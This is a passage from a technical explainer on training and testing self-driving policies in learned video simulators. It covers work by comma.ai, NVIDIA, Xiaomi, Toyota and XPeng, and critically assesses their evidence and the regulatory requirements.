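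CARLA now offers two hybrids of this kind. In one, CARLA supplies the map and the road users while NuRec renders the images, so the streets look real but must come from recordings. The other uses Cosmos Transfer, an NVIDIA network that changes the appearance of existing video. CARLA exports four versions of the same drive, showing colours, object types, distances and edges. The network combines these with a text prompt and can turn a sunny street into a snowy one.

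Cosmos Transfer works on finished videos in this set-up, so it can add variety to training data but does not give a policy new frames as it drives. CARLA's exact labels remain useful only if every object stays in place. Changing the weather should keep the labels accurate, though heavy snow may cover a lane line that is still labelled as visible. Replacing one type of vehicle with another is riskier, because a van is larger than the box around the small car it replaced.

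Wong and colleagues give their network more detailed input than boxes. They collect points from the recording car's lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and colour them using the camera images. A program separates each vehicle's points from those of the street. During simulation, it moves the vehicles' points to their new positions and projects all the points into the camera view. The network then turns this sparse image into a complete one.

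The scanner usually records only one side of a car, so a car seen from a new angle may have hardly any points. The program therefore adds a second picture that shows distances and uses a standard shape for each type of road user, such as a saloon car or a pedestrian. Wong and colleagues also damage most of the vehicles' points during training to prepare the network for incomplete cars.

A test of the method away from the recorded path made the ego vehicle change lanes in 300 clips where the human driver had not. With no real pictures for comparison, the test measured whether vehicles appeared where the simulator had placed them. The vehicles that a detection network found overlapped the expected outlines by 59.9 per cent, compared with 46.3 per cent for DriveArena. In a separate comparison with a simpler image generator, adding the coloured points raised the overlap from 46.9 to 50.9 per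 cent.

These percentages understate the accuracy somewhat, because the expected outlines use the standard shapes, which do not exactly fit the real cars. But the network had trained on the same 64 recorded drives, so the test covers new paths through familiar streets. Performance in an unfamiliar street could be worse.

### Networks that repair reconstructed images

Another kind of hybrid renders an image from the reconstruction, then corrects it with a neural network. NVIDIA offers a program called Fixer to make these corrections, and has also trained a version of its learned simulator to do so. The training data pair each damaged rendering with a clean image of the same view.

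An ordinary diffusion model starts from random noise, but the repair network starts from the damaged rendering. In terms of the earlier formulas, the rendering *y* takes the place of the noise ε, so the network has to learn the difference

*v* = *y* − *x*

where *x* is the clean picture. If a pixel should be 0.8 and the rendering has 0.5, the difference is −0.3, and subtracting it restores the right value. Where the rendering is already correct, the difference is zero and the network should leave the picture alone. This helps to preserve the real street, which a network starting from noise would have to generate again. The network also receives its own earlier frames, so that a repaired wall does not change from one frame to the next.

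In NVIDIA's published examples, the network removes blur, double images and floating fragments without changing the road layout. The company gives no error scores for these repairs. It would be useful to know how often the network removes a real object, such as a thin pole or a cyclist who looks like a floating fragment, because a policy tested on the repaired video could not react to the missing object.

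Repairing a reconstructed scene with a network also hides which parts were recorded and which were invented. An unrepaired rendering might have a visible hole behind a parked van, where the camera never looked. The network may fill this hole with empty pavement that looks as real as the rest of the street, although nobody knows whether a child was standing there. If the simulator stored a map of the filled-in pixels, an engineer investigating a failure could check whether the policy had reacted to something in the recording or something the network added.

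## Training and testing driving software in generated video

comma.ai's driving policy practises in generated video before it steers a customer's car. In the system that Goff and colleagues describe, it drives in closed loop, using the last two seconds of frames. Training also needs a correct action for every moment of the drive, which the log can't supply once the policy has left the human driver's path.

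### Where the correct action comes from

Besides the next frame, the simulator predicts the path a human driver would take over the next ten seconds, using a stack of extra layers. Running the vehicle model in reverse turns this path into a curvature and an acceleration, which become the training target for the policy.

A path predictor that received only past frames would be a poor teacher. Goff and colleagues found that such a predictor did not steer back from bad positions. If the policy let the car drift half a metre to the left, the predictor would tend to continue along the same line, because a car in that position in the logs is often there on purpose, for instance to pass a parked van, and stays there for a while.

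The extra second of later recording that the simulator receives solves this problem by showing where the human driver ended up, usually in a sensible place in the lane. The network then has to find a path from the car's present position to that later one, so it predicts a return to the lane.

The correction becomes stronger as the recorded second gets closer. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is parallel to its line but half a metre off it, and steers back evenly, first one way and then the other. With five seconds left, it can start on a gentle curve with a radius of 5,000 metres, but with two seconds left the radius has to be 800 metres.

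Only the simulator receives the recorded future. Many copies of the policy drive in parallel and send their drives to a central program, which adjusts the policy to move its actions closer to the targets. The policy thus learns from situations its own driving created, the condition Ross, Gordon and Bagnell set in 2010 for keeping errors from multiplying. Simulated driving trains only the part of the policy that combines information over time. That part gets its inputs from a separate image network trained beforehand on recordings.

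Targets based on the future can depend on information the policy could not have had. If the human driver changed lanes three seconds later, the target already points towards the next lane, even though the frames may show no reason for the change. comma.ai therefore gives the policy a signal shortly before each lane change in training, and the same signal triggers lane changes in use. The policy also predicts five possible paths instead of one, which reduces the tendency to average between them.

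The recorded future also limits what a policy can learn in the simulator. A simulated drive lasts at most seven seconds because it has to end when the recorded second begins. The recording also influences other events during the drive. In one published example, the traffic light turns green because it is green in the later frames. If the policy stopped at a junction that the human driver had crossed, the recorded second would show a place the car had not reached, and the simulator would have to reconcile the two. The method therefore suits small corrections to a human drive much better than decisions the human did not make.

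### Lane tests and 40,000 road trips

Goff and colleagues compared three policies: one trained only on recordings, one trained in reprojected video, and one trained in the learned simulator. They tested all three in MetaDrive, a hand-coded simulator not used in training. In each test, the policy had to either settle into a good lane position from slightly different starting points, on straight roads and in bends, or complete a lane change.

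| | Recordings only | Reprojected video | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-centre tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane changes completed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Path error on recorded drives (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy with the lowest error on recorded drives failed most of the driving tests. Training in simulation produced successful policies, whether the simulator was learned or based on reprojection. The learned simulator showed no advantage over reprojection in lane keeping, and its policy failed one more lane change. It is expected to do better in situations that these 44 tests leave out, such as night driving or larger departures from the recorded path. MetaDrive's computer graphics look quite different from camera video, so the two successful policies can't have passed by recognising faults specific to their training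 simulators.

comma.ai then released both policies to users of openpilot, its driver-assistance software. Over about two months, a group of 500 users produced these figures:

| | Reprojected video | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 47,047 | 40,026 |
| Share of time with the system engaged | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Share of distance with the system engaged | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The policies controlled only the steering. A conventional cruise control, which uses radar and detects the car ahead, handled the speed. The trips therefore did not test whether a policy trained in generated video brakes at the right moment.

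Engagement measures how much drivers use the system. Drivers would probably switch off a policy that wandered in its lane, so engagement for 52.5 per cent of the distance is good evidence that steering learned in generated video works on real roads. This engagement figure is weak evidence of safety, because an attentive driver has to supervise openpilot and can prevent a crash by taking over. The paper reports no rate of interventions or dangerous errors.

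The system was engaged for 52.5 per cent of the distance but only 29.9 per cent of the time, so cars moved on average about 2.6 times as fast with it engaged as without it. Much of the engaged driving was probably on fast roads, where lane keeping is easiest. The advantage of 4.4 percentage points over the other policy is hard to interpret because the paper does not explain how trips were divided between the two. Different routes or drivers could account for it.

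### How a policy can exploit a simulator's flaws

Training rewards a policy for producing the right action, even if it steers by the smears in reprojected frames instead of the lane markings.

comma.ai counters this by limiting the information that the image network passes on to about 700 bits. By comparison, an uncompressed colour image of only 128 by 256 pixels takes up 786,432 bits. During training, a program adds random noise to the image network's outputs. For each output, the amount of information that survives is at most

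½ log₂(1 + *S*)

where *S* is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. With *S* at 3, an output can transmit one bit, so 700 such outputs would use up the limit. If a faint smear changes an output by only a tenth as much, *S* falls to 0.03 and the output transmits about a fiftieth of a bit. The network could amplify the smear, but only by giving up capacity that it needs for the lane, the road edge and the car ahead.

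The limit can remove useful details along with the simulator's faults. A distant brake light may be as faint as a smear, and the noise can hide both. Goff and colleagues report no comparison with and without the limit, so its contribution to the good test results is unknown. The limit also cannot correct faults in information the policy must use. For instance, their simulator shifts the picture sideways by less than commanded, which could teach a policy to overcorrect on a real road.

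Policies also learn shortcuts from their other inputs. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a published planner to a new vehicle at Toyota's North American research centre. One of its inputs was the car's current acceleration, which already showed when the human driver in the log had begun to brake. The planner learned to slow down when the car was already slowing. The team found this by changing the acceleration while keeping the camera frames the same. They then set the input to zero in half of the training examples and added noise to it in the rest.

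### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning requires only a score for what happened, not a correct action at every step as imitation does, so the policy can try actions that no human driver took. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* describes reinforcement learning in the company's simulator. The policy proposes a path, and a controller and a vehicle model compute the car's movement from it. The simulator then returns new frames and a reward.

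The reward is a weighted sum of several terms. Progress along the road raises it, while collisions, leaving the road and jerky driving lower it. Another term penalises getting too close to a collision. If *t* is the number of seconds until the car would hit something at its present speed and direction, the term is

−max(0, min(1, (3 − *t*) / 1.5))

It is zero at three seconds or more, −0.5 at 2.25 seconds and −1 at 1.5 seconds or less. The program computes these terms from the stored positions of the car, the lanes and the other road users.

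A second network estimates how much reward is still to come. Call its estimate *V*. After each step, the training program computes

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next state) − *V*(current state)

where *r* is the reward just received and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. If *r* is 0.2, γ is 0.99 and the estimate rises from 3.0 to 3.1, δ is about 0.27, so the step went better than expected. The program combines δ over the following steps and makes actions with a positive total more likely. The method, proximal policy optimisation, limits each change. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, raising an action's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 improves the training score, but raising it further to 0.13 gains nothing more. This keeps a few lucky drives from changing the policy too much.

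Xiaomi tested the trained policy on 1,000 scenes from NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark. It collided in 0.4 per cent of them, compared with 1.2 per cent for the better of two policies without this training. It completed 96.3 per cent of the scenes, up from 95.2. It also made almost the same progress along the road, 84.5 per cent against 84.7, so the reduction in collisions did not come from driving much more slowly.

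The number of collisions fell from twelve to four, and with counts this small, chance may explain part of the drop. The larger problem is that Xiaomi trained and tested the policy in the same simulator. The test used new scenes, so the policy was not just repeating what it had memorised, but it could still exploit any weakness in the simulator that it had learned about in training. comma.ai avoids this problem by using MetaDrive, and Xiaomi could avoid it by repeating its test in another simulator.

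### A better score and more collisions

A badly chosen reward can make a policy worse. Zhu and colleagues at Toyota first trained their planner with a reward based on the NAVSIM score, which rates a whole planned path. The score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but when the planner drove in closed loop in generated video, its success rate fell from 82.2 to 78.1 per cent and its collision rate rose from 4.4 to 12.2 per cent.

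The reward depended on several seconds of each plan, but the car followed only the beginning before the planner made a new one. A plan that adds 0.2 metres per second too much in its first half second and corrects this later can still score well. If every plan does this and the planner replaces each one after half a second, the car never reaches the correction, and after five seconds it is travelling 2 metres per second too fast.

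Training the planner in the generated video as well is the obvious remedy, but producing new frames for every attempt takes a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the recorded frames and updated only the numbers that describe the car's own motion. They based the reward on the movement that resulted from repeated replanning, and favoured changes in speed within the range of human drivers. This raised the success rate to 95.2 per cent, which matched reinforcement learning in generated video, and each practice drive took one nineteenth of the computation.

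Some faults can therefore be corrected without generating any frames. This works over a few seconds because a small error in speed hardly changes the view. It is less suited to steering because recorded frames do not show the car drifting to one side. Toyota's success rates come from a learned simulator, so they do not show how the planner would drive on a road.

### What counts as a closed-loop test

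The term "closed loop" is used for different kinds of tests. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* classes the first version of NAVSIM as open loop. In that version, the policy plans once from recorded frames, and the simulator then moves the car along that plan for a few seconds. The second version adds one round of artificial follow-up views. Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA with traffic that reacts, and NVIDIA's AlpaSim, which uses realistic rendered images, are both fully closed loop.

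*HelloWorld* also distinguishes video that responds to a driver from a validated closed loop. A validated closed loop also needs a model that turns actions into vehicle movement, traffic that reacts, and measurements of how a policy drives in the simulator. Even with these, a developer needs to know whether the simulator's results agree with results from outside it.

### NVIDIA's ranking of four policies

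*NVIDIA OmniDreams* tested four driving policies in 501 recorded scenes. Each policy drove every scene in two 20-second runs, one with frames from the learned simulator and one with frames from NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction-based simulator. Both runs used the same traffic, vehicle physics and starting positions. NVIDIA counted collisions and departures from the road.

Three of the policies were versions of Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's driving model, with four cameras, two cameras and one camera. The fourth was built from the learned simulator. The policies ranked in the same order in both simulators. The one built from the learned simulator had the fewest incidents, followed by Alpamayo with four cameras, then two, then one. NVIDIA concludes that its learned simulator is a faithful substitute for the real world when comparing policies.

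The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. A policy that loses its side cameras will probably drive worse in any reasonable simulator, so the order of the three Alpamayo versions may be predictable. If it is, the fourth policy can go in only four places, and complete agreement by chance is more likely than if all 24 possible rankings were equally plausible. A harder test would use several independently developed policies of similar quality.

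The fourth policy was built from the network that generated the video, which could have given it an advantage there. It also came first in NuRec, so such an advantage cannot fully explain its ranking.

NVIDIA counted an incident only if the car was within four metres of its recorded path. NuRec's images are good that close to the path, so the limit makes it a better reference. But the limit also excludes the cases for which a learned simulator is most needed, such as when a policy takes a wrong turn and then hits something.

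NuRec is also a simulator, and in this test it used the same traffic and physics as the learned one. If the traffic model made other drivers too polite, both sets of results would be wrong in the same way and would still agree. The comparison therefore tests only the images. NVIDIA also limited the policies to one new plan every 533 milliseconds in both simulators, to match the learned simulator's chunks. Alpamayo's usual test allows ten plans per second, and the agreement may not hold at that rate.

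NVIDIA claims the same ranking only for all incidents combined. Safety decisions also depend on the type and number of incidents. Two simulators can rank two policies in the same order even if one simulator produces twice as many collisions for both policies.

### Comparisons with real cars

Xiaomi tested six versions of its driving policy in its learned simulator and in real vehicles. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports that both tests ranked the versions in the same order for dangerous lane changes and for braking too late, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The paper does not explain why the correlations are negative, but presumably one scale counts faults and the other gives higher scores for fewer faults.

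This evidence is more relevant than NVIDIA's because the comparison is with a real car. But with only six versions, the uncertainty is large. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.24 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.88, and about 0.09 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.84. If each version was better than the one before, almost any sensible test would rank them by age. Xiaomi also presents the two faults as examples, and does not report the distance driven, the number of faults on the road or results for other faults.

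XPeng uses its simulator to test and train its VLA 2.0 driving policy. In one example from *X-World*, the human driver had waited behind a car that turned out to be parked, and the company tested a policy that drove around it. In another, engineers added a cyclist who rode out from behind a car, and the policy stopped in time. XPeng also trains the policy by reinforcement learning on situations it handles badly, such as hidden pedestrians and hesitant lane changes in dense traffic.

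The company's next report, *X-World 1.6* (2026), examines how well the simulator reproduces known failures. If the old policy hit a kerb on the road but passes the same spot safely in the simulator, a safe simulated run by the new policy does not show that it fixes the problem. Each simulation begins with part of the recording from before the failure, so that the policy has time to respond.

Reviewers compared the new simulator with the previous version using the same cases and policy. The new version reproduced the failure more faithfully in 19 per cent of cases, about equally well in 77.4 per cent and less faithfully in 3.6 per cent. XPeng points out that these figures are not success rates. The 77.4 per cent includes cases in which both versions reproduced the failure and may include others in which neither did.

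XPeng also ran its policy on real video and on generated video of the same scenes, and compared where the planned paths ended. The average distance between the end points was 20.9 per cent smaller than with the old simulator, and the share of cases within one metre rose by 5.6 percentage points. Without the absolute figures, it is unclear how far apart the end points still are.

*X-World 1.6* states that the full training process has run from start to finish and that XPeng's road testers noticed improvements in the policy's driving, but it gives no measurements from the road. Testers who know that a policy is new may expect it to be better, so a blind comparison would be more convincing. XPeng also uses generated video without a closed loop, by turning dashcam clips from the internet into matching video for seven cameras and adding it to the policy's training data.

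Waymo's announcement of its simulator contains no comparison with road results.

### What regulators ask for

European regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence for an automated vehicle. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows it especially for situations that are hard to stage on a test track or a road. The manufacturer must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the scenario in question, and how well its results match physical tests.

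The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) requires an assessment of five properties of a simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and conditions under test. Both regulations predate the current learned simulators, and their requirements apply to any kind of simulation.

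Such rules would require more than a matching ranking, because an authority has to decide whether one particular vehicle is safe. It needs to know how far the simulated results are from the real ones in each kind of situation. Measuring this is laborious with learned simulators, because retraining can change their behaviour in every situation at once. A manufacturer would therefore have to repeat the comparison for each new version. XPeng's newer simulator, for example, reproduced 3.6 per cent of failures less faithfully than the older one.

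### Turning the simulator into the driver

A network that predicts road video well has to represent where the lanes are and how other cars move, and a driving policy needs the same information. A world-action model uses one network to predict video and to drive. NVIDIA built one from the single-camera version of *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, starting from a training stage before the simulator learned to follow maps and boxes.

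NVIDIA added information from a second, telephoto camera, along with a token for each frame that encodes the car's movement over the previous 1.6 seconds. This token can attend to the current and earlier video, but the video cannot attend to it. A small network then uses the result to turn random noise into a path for the next 6.4 seconds, as in video generation. NVIDIA trained the model to remove noise from video and paths together.

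In use, the large network processes the recent frames once and the small one runs four times to produce the path, without generating any video. This avoids most of the computation that makes learned simulators slow.

NVIDIA compared this policy with Alpamayo 1.5, which has about ten billion weights, five times as many. Both drove for 20 seconds in each of 574 scenes from the NuRec dataset and made ten new plans per second:

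| Share of scenes with a collision | Alpamayo 1.5 | Policy from the video model |
|---|---|---|
| All collisions | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| Front | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Side | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Rear | 5.3% | 3.0% |

Most of the improvement is in rear collisions, which fell from about 30 scenes to 17. Front collisions, where the policy most likely drove into something, fell by only about one scene. In a rear collision, another vehicle has usually run into the ego vehicle. If the traffic in these scenes did not react properly, a policy could avoid such collisions by keeping closer to the human driver's speed, without being any better at detecting danger.

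The result still shows that a much smaller policy built from a video model can compete with a specialised one, but not that learning to generate video was the cause. The two policies differ in design, and the smaller one had trained on other scenes from the same dataset. *DriveWAM* is more informative about the cause because it compares the same policy trained with and without video prediction.

Developers can combine this approach with reinforcement learning. *SimWAM* (2026), another world-action model for driving, applies rewards directly to the part of the network that generates the path.

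NVIDIA also proposes training a single network to generate the video and drive in it. That could save computation, but it would make the simulator a poor test of the driving. If the network had learned that cyclists never swerve, it would leave them too little room when driving, and the test would miss the mistake because the generated cyclists would always ride straight.
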